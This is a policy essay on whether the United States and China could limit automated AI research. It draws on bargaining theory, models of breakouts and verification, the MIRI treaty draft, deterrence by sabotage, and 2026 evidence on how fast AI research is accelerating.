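The standard account of this problem is the political scientist Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). War destroys things that both sides want, so there is nearly always some peaceful division that both would prefer to fighting. One reason rational states sometimes fight anyway is the commitment problem. A state that expects to become stronger can't credibly promise not to use its strength, so its rival may prefer to fight before the balance changes.

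Suppose two states are dividing benefits worth 100 over many years, and a war would destroy 20 and give the winner the other 80. Each has a 50% chance of winning today, so each expects 40 from a war, and both would rather split the benefits evenly. But next year one of them will have a 90% chance of winning. It will then expect 72 from a war and refuse anything less, which leaves its rival with at most 28. The rival can expect 40 by fighting now. The rising state would promise a permanent even split to avoid that war, since 50 is better than 40, but next year it would have no reason to keep the promise. Even if it gave its rival everything this year, that wouldn't make up for the smaller share the rival would get in all the years after.

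Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) gives the general condition for bargaining to break down, which is that the shift in power is larger than what the two sides save by not fighting. In the example, the rising state's expected gain from a war goes up by 32, while peace saves only 20. If its chance of winning rose only to 70%, its expected gain would go up by 16. Its rival could then still get 44 next year, so it would have no reason to fight for 40 now. The shift also has to be rapid, because a state that rises slowly has many years in which to compensate its rival. Automated research could produce a shift that is both large and rapid.

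Neither state in this example misunderstands the other. Fearon stresses that the declining state attacks because it fears the peace it would have to accept later, not because it expects an invasion. With AI, too, a government could be sure that its rival would never attack it and still dread having to accept the rival's terms on everything else. More trust or better communication would not remove that fear. By contrast, Fearon finds it far-fetched that two states would fail to cooperate in a pure stag hunt, where they could simply talk to each other. That seems too optimistic if neither knows how frightened the other is, but a shift in power is still the harder problem.

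States that deal with each other repeatedly can often keep an agreement by threatening to retaliate. Fearon illustrates when this fails with two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than duel, but would each most like to shoot the other in the back. The victim can't retaliate, so the threat fails even if the two would otherwise meet every day for years. A state that gained a decisive strategic advantage would likewise be safe from retaliation. Fearon doubts that leaders often face such an extreme case, and notes that they did not reason this way even in July 1914. A smaller first-mover advantage would rule out some agreements but not all.

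Suppose the United States and China agree to limit automated AI research, and either can leave at any time. While the limit lasts, both states acquire more chips, their researchers have ideas they can't yet test at scale, and safety research may reduce the risk of losing control. Each state will be most tempted to leave when its own prospects in a race are best, which is likely to be when its rival's are poor. A government that expects its position to worsen therefore has a reason to refuse the limit or leave first, even if it would prefer a limit that both kept permanently.

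The same difficulty arises if the limit succeeds. Most proposals would lift it once automated research is safe enough. Whichever side leads when the limit is lifted can automate without much danger and wins the prize that both had given up. No promise to share that prize would be binding.

### What a secret breakout would gain

The temptation to cheat depends on how far a state can get before its rival reacts. Suppose both sides have agreed to do research at normal speed, but one secretly runs automated research four times as fast. If the other finds out after three months, the cheating state will have made twelve months of normal progress and its rival three, a lead of nine months.

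In general, the gain is the extra speed multiplied by the time until detection. The table gives it in months of normal progress.

| Secret speed | Detection after 1 month | After 3 months | After 6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twice normal | 1 | 3 | 6 |
| Four times normal | 3 | 9 | 18 |
| Ten times normal | 9 | 27 | 54 |

If a cheat works at four times normal speed, detecting it after one month instead of three cuts its gain from nine months to three. Limiting the cheat to twice normal speed, for example by ensuring it has few chips outside the monitored sites, also cuts the gain to three months, even if detection still takes three months. An agreement can do both, which cuts the gain to one month.

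The rival also has to respond after detecting a violation. If it spends two more months checking the evidence and restarting its own programme, the nine-month gain grows to fifteen months. Once the rival can also run at four times normal speed, the gap stops growing. The rival then remains three and three-quarter months behind in calendar time, because it needs that long to make fifteen months' worth of normal progress. A lag of that length might be tolerable in an ordinary industry.

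Assuming a constant speed is probably too simple, though, because automated research might speed itself up. Suppose the secret programme runs at twice normal speed in its first month, four times in its second and eight times in its third. After three months it is eleven months ahead, which is not much worse than the nine-month lead it would have at a constant four times normal speed. But if it goes undetected for a fourth month and its speed doubles again, its lead grows to 26 months, compared with twelve at the constant speed. Early detection is therefore worth much more if research accelerates.

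Detection is also partly a matter of luck. If inspectors have a one in three chance of catching the programme each month, they take three months on average, but the programme has a 30% chance of staying secret for more than three months and a 9% chance of staying secret for more than six. A government deciding whether to sign would have to consider the unlucky cases as well as the average.

The same breakout would have different effects for the leader and the follower. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, estimated in 2026 that Chinese models were about eight months behind American ones. If cheating gained China nine months, it would move a month ahead, while the same gain for the United States would extend its lead to seventeen months. Each state would therefore find the other's gain very hard to accept.

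### How inspection can weaken the state that allows it

The obvious answer to secret cheating is to let the other side look. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, model a state that might arm in secret and a rival that monitors it. The deal gives the first state a reward for complying, and the rival withdraws the reward if it finds cheating. Leaving out the discounting of future payoffs, the deal can deter secret cheating if

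(λ + τ(1 − λ))S ≥ λG − k.

Here λ is the chance that a secret programme succeeds in a given month, and τ is the chance that monitoring catches one that has not yet succeeded. S is the total the two states save by having a deal, G is what the cheat gains from success, and k is the programme's monthly cost. The left-hand side is the reward the cheat can expect to lose, and the right-hand side is what it can expect to gain.

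The faster a programme is likely to succeed, the more reliable monitoring has to be, even when the prize stays the same. Suppose S is 20, G is 100 and k is 1. If the programme has a 5% chance of success each month, monitoring must have at least a 16% chance of catching it each month. That minimum rises to 39% if the monthly chance of success is 10%, and to 94% if it is 20%.

Coe and Vaynman also show that if inspection had no side effects, some level of monitoring would always be enough for a deal, however tempting it was to cheat. With near-perfect monitoring, the rival would learn of cheating at once and could respond just as it would have done without an agreement. Signing would leave it no worse off militarily, and both sides would save the cost of an arms race while the agreement held. A large first-mover advantage therefore does not by itself rule out a limit. However, the result assumes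 that a state can arm only a little between inspections, so a very fast research programme would have to be inspected very often.

Inspectors checking compliance may also learn how to attack the site, or how weak the state is elsewhere. The monitoring state may then gain more by exploiting this knowledge than by keeping the agreement, and the other state, foreseeing this, refuses inspections. Coe and Vaynman argue that Iraq obstructed inspections after suspending its weapons programmes because it feared that the United States would use them to overthrow Saddam Hussein. A deal is possible only if some level of access reveals enough to deter cheating but too little to be worth exploiting.

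This logic favours a speed cap over a ban in one respect. Coe and Vaynman point out that limiting a capable state to a hundred nuclear weapons requires less monitoring than limiting it to none, because a few extra weapons change less when the state already has a hundred. Likewise, a state that cheats by working at four times normal speed for three months gains nine months on a rival working at normal speed, but twelve on one that has stopped completely. A ban might still be simpler to check, because inspectors can more easily recognise a forbidden activity than measure the speed of a permitted one.

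### What inspectors could see in a data centre

Automated research is hard to identify because it looks much like the other work a data centre does. The same chips can answer customers' questions in the morning and run research agents in the afternoon. An AI system writing software for a bank uses the chips in much the same way as one writing software for its own successor. To tell them apart with confidence, an inspector might have to read the code or the instructions, which could contain the company's most valuable ideas.

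A data centre may also hold a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who copies them has the model. IFP says that well-resourced states can already steal weights and that AI companies can't reliably stop them. American officials would worry that inspectors might make theft easier. A follower that obtained the leader's methods and weights could catch up and then leave the agreement, in which case the inspections would have caused the shift in power they were supposed to prevent.

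China would worry instead about what American inspectors would learn. They would find out how many advanced chips China has, and so how well the export controls are working. They would also find out which buildings and power supplies its AI programme depends on, which would be useful in an attack.

Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, examined 24 military technologies and found that states tend not to reach agreement when the military version of a technology is hard to tell from the civilian one and both are used throughout the armed forces and the economy. They call this combination a "dead zone" and place cyberweapons and most space technology in it. They expect AI to end up there too, and suggest that states regulate what others do with the technology instead of what they possess. That would be little help with automated research, because a party that cheated would already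 have its lead by the time the effects became visible.

This pessimism may go too far for automated AI research, since it concerns military AI in general. Frontier research still needs thousands of specialised chips, which are physical objects. NVIDIA designs most of them, and TSMC manufactures them using machines that only ASML makes. A register of sales, combined with checks on location, could show roughly how many chips each state has and where they are. It could also reveal that some are missing and put an upper limit on how fast a hidden programme could run.

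A chip register would not show what the chips are doing or who is using them. IFP reports that, according to the White House, the Chinese company Moonshot AI trained its Kimi K3 model by using American chips in Thailand over the internet. A register would have listed those chips as being in Thailand. It would also miss smuggled chips, unless investigators traced them, and any chips that China made for itself and did not declare.

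Metering a data centre's power use might help to distinguish training from ordinary use. But research agents writing code and planning experiments are a form of ordinary use, and many of the experiments involve only small training runs. Metering could probably reveal a huge undeclared training run, but ten thousand agents doing research would be harder to detect in a data centre whose operator claims to be serving customers.

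### A treaty that controls the chips and the research

The most detailed attempt to deal with these problems is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It would restrict both AI chips and AI research, because neither restriction would be enough alone.

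The treaty measures training by the number of floating-point operations, or single steps of arithmetic. It would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for those above 10²². Training that refines an existing model would have a lower ceiling of 10²³. These limits are strict enough to rule out repeating the training of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, although people could still use existing models.

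Under the treaty described in MIRI's *Summary*, states would move every cluster of chips more powerful than 16 NVIDIA H100s (about $500,000 in 2025) into a monitored facility. By a rough calculation, 16 H100s would need a few weeks at most to reach the threshold for monitoring, but years to reach the threshold for prohibition. A small hidden cluster could therefore run experiments but could not train a large model. American and Chinese inspectors would both have to approve monitored runs on site, and they would examine sensitive data under supervision inside the facility to reduce leaks.

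The research rules matter more for automated research. They would forbid or control work on methods that make general AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. They would also cover work that makes cheating easier, such as training a model across scattered sites. States would check compliance by interviewing researchers and protecting whistleblowers, and could ask for inspections at short notice. The United States and China would also rely on their own intelligence services.

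These terms address both parts of the breakout calculation. Counting the chips reduces how fast a state could cheat, and having foreign inspectors on site shortens the time to detection. A state could still leave, but it would have to give twelve months' notice and, during that time, cooperate with steps to remove its capacity to build superintelligence. A state intent on breakout would presumably ignore these requirements, but expelling the inspectors would immediately alert its rival.

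States that refused to join would face export controls, sanctions and visa bans. As a last resort, members could use cyberattacks or military force against a facility developing superintelligence, if they explained their reasons publicly and stopped when the facility stopped that work. Scher and colleagues extend these measures to non-members because they estimate that an American pause would last only about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a joint American and Chinese pause would last perhaps a couple of years before someone else caught up.

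The main objection is that the leader would have to give up its lead and whatever good more capable AI would do. Scher and colleagues admit this, and add that inspections could leak secrets, industry would bear large costs, and there would be some authoritarian risk. They reply that even a 10% chance of human extinction would be unacceptable, so racing is worse. That is a good reply to a government that accepts the estimate, but not to one that puts the danger much lower, and as the two-state model showed, a single confident government is enough to prevent a limit.

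The council that runs the treaty would begin with only the United States and China and would decide unanimously, including on short-notice inspections, so each could apparently block an inspection of itself. The other state would at least know about the block and could respond by leaving the treaty. A more serious weakness is that the treaty is meant to halt progress before AI systems can automate AI research, but in 2026 companies were already using their existing models for much of this work. Limits on new training runs don't prevent that, so the treaty would have to rely mainly on its research rules, which are the hardest part to verify. Scher and colleagues warn that advances in AI could make the treaty less effective.

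### Sharing knowledge with the follower

Fearon noted that a rising state can sometimes avoid a preventive war by transferring some of its new strength to its rival, as European powers used to do with territory. In the pact that Stafford and Trager model, the leader transfers knowledge instead. The follower stops its own research, and each time the leader makes a discovery, it gives the follower an older one, so the leader stays ahead by the same margin. If either breaks the pact, both go back to racing.

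If the leader shares its knowledge in return for the follower staying out of the race, the follower gains that knowledge without paying for the research. The leader can be sure of reaching the decisive breakthrough first, and both face fewer accidents because only one of them is trying out new technology. Sharing knowledge works better than paying money. If the leader paid the follower to stay out, the gap would keep growing until the follower could no longer threaten to catch up, and then the leader might stop paying. The follower would foresee this and rejoin the race while it still had a chance, so the leader would not start paying. Sharing knowledge keeps the follower close enough to threaten a race, which gives the leader a reason to keep sharing.

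A larger gap makes the follower more willing to keep to a pact but the leader less willing. In one of Stafford and Trager's examples, the pact works when the leader is two discoveries ahead. With a lead of only one, the follower would rather race, and with a lead of three or more, the leader would rather stop sharing. They also found cases in which a pact survives even though the leader can't see whether the follower is doing secret research, mainly when the breakthrough is far off or accidents are likely and damaging.

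One historical example is the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which countries without nuclear weapons got help with civilian nuclear power. It also suggests a danger, because some studies found that countries receiving such help were more likely to seek weapons. Knowledge about AI would be even harder to confine to harmless uses. A better way to train a medical model might also work for a model that does AI research.

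A bigger problem is that the pact ends with the leader keeping the decisive breakthrough and the follower suffering the harm of having lost. In the model, the follower accepts this because it would probably have lost anyway and has received years of shared discoveries in return. But if the breakthrough may be only a year or two away, the follower would receive few discoveries while still risking a great deal. The pact also leaves the leader free to automate its research, so it would reduce the number of dangerous programmes from two to one without limiting the remaining one.

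A more promising version might have both states hold back from automated research while the leader shared safety methods and older models. This would give the follower something in return for its restraint and keep it from falling too far behind. But it would reverse American policy and probably go against Washington's view of what the lead is for. Letting the follower use the leader's models over the internet would be easier for the leader to accept but less useful to the follower, because the leader could cut off access at any time.

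### Threatening to sabotage a breakout

Some writers think that states could deter a breakout without trusting each other. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) introduced the idea of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, named after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They expect that any great power would threaten to sabotage a rival's project before the rival could turn its lead in AI into permanent dominance. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* lists cyberattacks on data centres and physical strikes on computing and energy infrastructure as possible means of sabotage.

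A credible threat to destroy a rival's data centres lowers the value of cheating, because a nine-month lead is worth much less if the data centres that produced it can be destroyed. The threat also doesn't depend on anyone keeping a promise, since a state that fears domination would want to carry it out anyway. It would therefore be most effective where the commitment problem is most severe.

But the threat works only if the rival notices the programme in time, and Katzke and Futerman's warning about war has the same weakness. If the chance of detection is again one in three each month, a programme that needs six months will finish unseen 9% of the time, and one that needs three months, 30% of the time. The deterrent therefore weakens as research gets faster, which is when states would most need it.

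The threat could also lead to the war it was meant to prevent. The essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's argument to superintelligence and argues that there is a significant risk of pre-emptive war before any state builds it. A government would have to decide from incomplete evidence whether its rival was about to win, and waiting for better evidence could mean acting too late. The government might well strike a programme that was not dangerous. The state it attacked, which could have nuclear weapons, would then have to decide how to respond.

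Replying to critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue that deterrence can work with the right stabilising measures. The case is stronger if great powers would try sabotage even without a written doctrine, since clear rules would then be better than none. MIRI makes a similar argument for including force in its treaty, under which members could try inspections and sanctions first.

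Sabotage and inspection interfere with each other, however. A state that expects an attack has good reason to hide its data centres, spread them out and keep foreigners away from them, which makes both secret cheating and mistaken attacks more likely. Inspectors could reassure a rival that there is nothing to attack, but they could also reveal the locations of potential targets.

### Preparing verification before agreeing a limit

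IFP would start building the means to verify a limit now and leave the decision about imposing one for later. It made 23 recommendations to American policymakers after the employees' letter on pacing. It worries that if governments suddenly wanted a limit today, they could check compliance only with large-scale inspections or by shutting down data centres. They would then have no practical way to slow the dangerous work while letting the rest continue. IFP does not claim that the present state of AI justifies slowing research down.

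The technologies that IFP wants to develop would answer a narrow question about compliance while revealing little else. If they worked, they would ease the conflict between transparency and security that Coe and Vaynman describe. Besides power meters, IFP discusses three:

- Secure hardware in the chips could confirm particular facts about how they are being used.
- An automatic system could rerun a small sample of a data centre's work and check that the results match what the operator declared.
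- An AI inspector could examine secret information, report only whether the state had broken the agreement, and then have its memory wiped.

None of these is ready. IFP says that by some optimistic counts, barely 50 people in the world work in the field. It wants a consortium of government and industry to pay for prototypes and build a data centre that outsiders can fully verify. It also proposes a contest in which teams run real AI work on small clusters under mock agreements. Teams would win prizes for cheating undetected and for proving that another team cheated. This is a sensible way to test the equipment, because governments would have strong reasons to tamper with it.

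Even if the verification equipment worked well, both governments would have to trust it. China might suspect that a verification system in an American chip contained a backdoor for American spies, and the United States might suspect China of having altered it. If the inspector were an AI, the states would also be relying on an AI system to enforce an agreement they made because they doubted they could control AI systems. Joint development would help with the mutual suspicion, so IFP suggests that the two governments use their talks on AI risk to discuss which technologies they would accept, and whether they would check each other or leave that to a third party. It also wants them to develop common guidelines for managing automated research, and points out that companies from both countries signed safety commitments in Seoul in 2024.

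Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, which covers arms control in general, argues that both sides must be open to an agreement before anyone can seriously work out how to enforce it. By this reasoning, IFP may be working on enforcement too early. But a government's willingness to negotiate depends partly on whether it thinks it could catch the other side cheating. Verification tools also take years to develop, while an alarming accident could change political opinion in a week. The tools are therefore worth developing even if they are never needed, especially since they would cost very little compared with the data centres they would monitor.

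Another part of IFP's plan is harder to reconcile with an agreement. It wants the United States to tighten export controls and stop Chinese companies from learning from American models. IFP thinks this could, at best, extend the American lead from about eight months to more than two years, giving the United States more time to manage the risks and more leverage in negotiations. Like Amodei's similar plan, this makes sense for the United States, but it would also present China with the problem Fearon described. China would face a rival about to become much stronger and would have a reason to act before that happened. If Stafford and Trager are right, a leader that gets too far ahead may also stop needing a deal.

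IFP answers that no lead would last, because spies could steal the models and training a given model takes less and less computing power. China would eventually have the same dangerous technology as the United States and the same reasons to want it limited. This explains why the two states might cooperate later, but China would have to believe that the United States will still want an agreement after two years of trying to get further ahead.

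Verification can show what a state is doing now, but not what it will want to do later. If one state secretly resumed restricted research, verification could expose it, and the other state could then restart its own research within weeks instead of months. Whether that was soon enough would depend on how quickly a small lead grows.

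## Whether a lead in automated research grows

Chris Brose, president of the American defence company Anduril, thinks a state that loses the lead in AI may never regain it, because its rival's AI could keep improving too fast to catch. Thiessen (2026), in *The AI danger that matters most?*, uses this argument to oppose any slowdown. But a lead in automated research could also hold steady or shrink, depending on how quickly good ideas run out and how much computing power each side has. The follower might also copy the leader's work.

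### A growth equation for automated research

Let A be the level of a lab's software, meaning how much the lab can do with a given amount of computing power. If A doubles, the lab can do the same work with half the chips. Let K be its computing power, or compute. Once AI systems do all the research, a simple equation for the rate at which the software improves is

g = k·(A·K)^λ·A^(−β).

The rate g is proportional, so 0.1 per year means 10% growth a year. The product A·K is the lab's research effort. AI researchers are programs running on chips, so a lab can run more of them if it gets more chips or if better software lets each chip run more of them. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much extra effort helps. If λ is 0.5, four times as many AI researchers only double the rate of progress, because some of them duplicate each other's work or have to wait for each other's results. The exponent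 β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.5, then after a fourfold improvement in software, the same effort produces progress at half the rate. The constant k sets the overall speed.

Better software therefore has two opposite effects. It adds AI researchers, which multiplies g by A^λ, and it uses up the easy ideas, which multiplies g by A^(−β). With constant compute, progress speeds up if r = λ/β is above 1, continues at a steady rate if r is 1, and slows down if r is below 1.

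Suppose two labs have the same constant compute and neither copies the other. Both start with a software level of 1, but the follower starts six months after the leader. Each lab's software initially improves fast enough to double every six months. The table shows where they are three years after the leader started.

| λ and β | r | Leader's software | Follower's software | Leader's advantage when the follower starts | Leader's advantage after three years |
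|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.4 | 1.25 | 216 | 70 | 2.05 times | 3.07 times |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 1 | 64 | 32 | 2 times | 2 times |
| 0.5 and 0.6 | 0.83 | 32 | 20 | 1.95 times | 1.65 times |

The follower repeats whatever the leader did six months earlier, so it is always exactly six months behind. A growing lead therefore means a growing ratio of the leader's software to the follower's. When r is 1.25, the leader's software is doubling every three and a half months by the end of the third year, so a six-month delay produces a much larger ratio than it did at the start. Brose is right that the follower in this example never catches up. It never catches up when r is 0.83 either, but in that case the ratio shrinks every year.

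The gap in months changes only if the labs have different amounts of compute. If the leader has four times as much and λ is 0.5, it works twice as fast as the follower does at the same level of software. In one year it makes the progress that takes the follower two years, so its lead grows by a year every year, whatever r is.

### Estimates of r

Researchers estimate r from the past returns on AI research. In the equation, if research input grows at a steady rate, software eventually grows r times as fast. If the input doubled every twelve months and the software doubled every eight, r would be 1.5. The input is some combination of researchers and compute, and researchers often measure the output by how much the compute needed to reach a given test score has fallen.

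Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, concluded that the feedback loop could overcome diminishing returns and speed up AI progress significantly. They call this runaway growth an intelligence explosion, or a "software-only" one if it happens without additional chips. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) cites Ho and Whitfill, whose central estimates of r in three subfields of AI are between 1.2 and 1.9.

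Such estimates are very uncertain. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* covers computer vision, language models and reinforcement learning (training by trial and error). It gives a high probability to r being above 1, but some of its estimates fall below 1, and it warns that the data on inputs and outputs are poor.

Even the difference between an r of 1.2 and an r of 1.9 matters a great deal. In the example with two labs, with λ still at 0.5, the leader's advantage after three years is about 2.8 times if r is 1.2 and more than 30,000 times if r is 1.9. In the second case, progress under the equation becomes infinitely fast less than a month later. No real process does that, so r would have to fall at some point. The estimates also come from years in which people did most of the research, and nobody knows whether the same returns would apply to millions of AI researchers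 working on a fixed number of chips.

### Whether compute would hold research back

The equation treats research effort as a matter of running more AI researchers, but those researchers also need chips for their experiments. If software improved tenfold and the number of chips stayed the same, ten times as many researchers might be waiting to use them. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists this shortage of compute for experiments among several possible bottlenecks. Labs could also run short of compute for training new models or for running the AI researchers themselves. People could become the bottleneck if AI systems can do only part of the work.

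Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how well researchers' work can replace compute, using the elasticity of substitution. This describes how much a lab changes its mix of compute and researchers when one becomes cheaper relative to the other. If the elasticity is above 1, cleverer researchers can make up for scarce experiments, for example by choosing them better, and an r above 1 is enough for an explosion. If it is below 1, the available compute caps research effort, and an explosion requires ideas to get easier to find as software improves (a negative β). Whitfill and Wu find that fairly implausible, because a constant number of human researchers could then have caused an explosion too.

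They used 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay in those years, which let them examine how the labs responded. When they counted research compute directly, the elasticity was 2.58, which makes an explosion possible. They then counted the number of experiments each lab could run at close to the size of its largest models, since results from small models may not carry over to big ones, and the elasticity was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their theory, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

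The data can't show which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a news report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. That assumption makes the number of large experiments constant, and they admit that the estimate using those experiments could therefore be "badly wrong". The staff numbers also include people who do no research.

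If β is 0.4, as in the first row of the table, but compute limits research effort from the beginning, the leader's advantage falls from 1.84 times when the follower starts to 1.32 times after three years, instead of rising to 3.07. Going first would then matter much less, and the gap between the two states would come mainly from their difference in compute.

Work from 2026 hasn't settled whether a lead in automated research grows. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates two ways better technology helps research: it gets more AI work out of each chip, and it shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do. But its model explicitly leaves out shortages of compute for experiments and training. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* describes the evidence on compute as mixed. On the limited data available, a software-only explosion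 would be impossible if experiments need proportionally more compute as models grow, and it is unclear whether they do.

A related worry is that some techniques give large gains only in very large training runs. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives the invented example of a technique that makes a small training run 1.1 times as efficient and a huge one four times as efficient. A lab with a fixed number of chips could not keep getting such gains by training ever larger models, so past progress may overstate what it would achieve. Davidson thinks the effect is probably small, because companies seem to measure their algorithmic progress every few months, and their training runs don't grow much in that time.

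### Signs of acceleration in 2026

Anthropic's 2026 report on recursive self-improvement included a figure for the company's code output in the second quarter of the year. More code doesn't necessarily mean faster research, and Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, tried to work out how the two are related. Suppose researchers used to spend half their time writing code, and every project needs coding and other work in fixed proportions. Even if coding became instantaneous, they could finish at most twice as many projects, so their code output could at most double. If it more than doubles, either the other work isn't such a strict bottleneck or people are writing more code for each idea. Kwa notes that others at METR disagree with the assumptions and the conclusion.

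METR's own assessment of Anthropic is better evidence. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR spent 11 weeks on it, examined internal data on released and unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, with a range of 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the test results are analysed. Including other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4 times. METR was confident that faster growth in compute did not explain the change, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. It also saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

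Outsiders can't check most of the evidence on whether a lead grows. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, because publishing it could have helped other developers. That is a good commercial reason, but the Chinese government, for example, would have to take the most important evidence on trust.

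Cotra (2026) points out in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. Mowshowitz (2026) draws a similar conclusion in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, but allows that the estimates could be wrong or that researchers could still hit a bottleneck.

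Anthropic's models may have begun improving faster in late 2025 because the company belatedly adopted a training method that had already worked for OpenAI, rather than because AI coding agents accelerated its research. The blogger nostalgebraist, in a November 2026 entry in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, observes that OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. Anthropic's later acceleration was of similar size. AI coding agents were too weak in 2024 to explain OpenAI's acceleration, so they may not be needed to explain Anthropic's either. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* also finds that progress sped up at about the time reasoning models arrived. It does not find this on an index built from one machine-learning benchmark, which gives models only five attempts to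 submit working code and no outside tools.

This explanation is plausible and, if correct, would make the METR finding less relevant to automated research. But METR saw internal evidence that nostalgebraist did not, and still attributed most of the acceleration to AI. Both may be partly right, since METR also thinks other factors probably played a larger role in late 2025, when the acceleration began.

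Even if AI caused the whole doubling, r might still be below 1. Research can speed up because AI systems take over more of the work, and that gain ends once they do all of it. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, therefore treats METR's finding as strong evidence that full automation will come soon, but only moderate evidence that progress will keep accelerating afterwards. The finding counts against the view that compute strictly limits research, because on that view the extra AI labour should have made little difference. A compute bottleneck could still appear later, and Davidson thinks the outcome "could go either way". Davidson estimates that full automation would make progress two to three times as fast even without further acceleration.

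In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) published perplexity scores, which measure how well OpenAI's models predict text after pretraining. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed the results for 13 models on a fixed sample from OpenAI's codebase. The logarithm of perplexity fell by 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and then by 0.156 a year from February 2026, about seven times as fast. If these are natural logarithms, perplexity fell by about 2% a year in the first period and about 14% a year in the second.

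This acceleration may reflect OpenAI's earlier difficulties more than automated research. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of ordinary human research all at once. The scores fit that account fairly well. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) notes that the scores barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, so OpenAI's progress in that period must have come almost entirely from later stages of training.

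The measurements are also open to doubt. The text sample was small, and the philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artifact. The scores may also not account for a change in how OpenAI's models split text into pieces. That change came with GPT-4o in 2024, so it might hide some earlier progress but could hardly explain a sudden improvement in 2026. In response, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) published Anthropic's own curve, which also falls over time. Kaplan points out that the measure leaves out reinforcement learning, which teaches models to write code and solve science problems. It would therefore miss much of what makes a model useful as a researcher.

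The evidence makes it likely that AI research sped up in 2026, partly because of AI. It is much less informative about r, which determines whether the leader's advantage would grow after full automation.

### How far ahead the United States is

Most estimates put the Chinese lag in late 2026 at six to nine months. Dan Wang of the Hoover Institution gives that range in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, and IFP estimates eight months. A comment on Abu Baker (2026), in *Mo Abu Baker's Shortform*, compares particular models. The Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro, released on October 23, scored 162 on an index that Epoch AI compiles from many tests. The first American model to score higher, GPT-5.5 Pro, was released on April 23, exactly six months earlier.

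Such comparisons use models that the public can test, and companies in both countries may have better ones that they haven't released. If the public models are six months apart, the systems that would do the automated research could therefore be further apart or closer together.

The American advantage in compute is much larger. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) gave the United States 77% of total AI computing capacity and China 12%, a ratio of more than six to one. Wang puts the ratio at about seven to one in November 2026, and the research organisation Forethought puts it at about nine to one. CNAS (2025), an American think tank, expected this advantage to reinforce itself, because the country with the most compute can both train the best models and run the experiments that lead to more efficient ones.

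The American lead in models has not grown as that argument would suggest. RAND described Chinese models as closing the gap when the United States already had six times the compute, and in late 2026 they are still less than a year behind. One explanation is that China copies much of what American companies discover. Another is that compute mattered less when people did nearly all the research, because a lab couldn't turn extra chips into extra researchers. If the second explanation is right, the American lead could start to grow as AI systems take over the research.

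### Whether the United States can afford pacing

In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, a Forethought analysis, Parrack (2026) assumes that pacing would be good for safety and examines whether it would be safe for the United States. Pacing could mean, for example, that companies limit the compute they use for research while continuing to sell AI services. Parrack concludes that it would be safe for the United States because the country's main advantage is its lead of several years in compute, rather than its lead of a few months in research.

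The nine-to-one ratio is for the two countries as a whole. A leading American lab has only about 3.5 times as much compute as its Chinese counterpart, and Parrack estimates that this makes the American lab's research about 1.9 times as fast. The growth equation gives the same result if λ is 0.5, since the square root of 3.5 is about 1.9. With λ at 0.3 the research would be 1.5 times as fast, and with λ at 0.7, 2.4 times.

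By this calculation, the American lab could match the Chinese lab's speed with 29% of its research compute. If it used twice as much as the Chinese lab, which is one of Parrack's suggestions, its lead would still grow by about five months a year, and it could use the rest for safety work and security.

Parrack also argues that pacing may not slow companies down at all. Failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release delayed OpenAI by weeks or months in 2026, and a steadier pace might have avoided them. This is the weakest part of the analysis, because if pacing didn't slow companies down, they would already have a selfish reason to do it and nobody would need to ask Congress for a law. More likely, each company expects to avoid the next accident, and accidents harm outsiders more than they harm the company.

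In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose limiting the share of a company's compute that goes into making models more capable. In their example, that share is 64% before the limit. They estimate that capping it at 15% from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by about a year. That is longer than the American lead over China, so the cap at first appears to let China move ahead.

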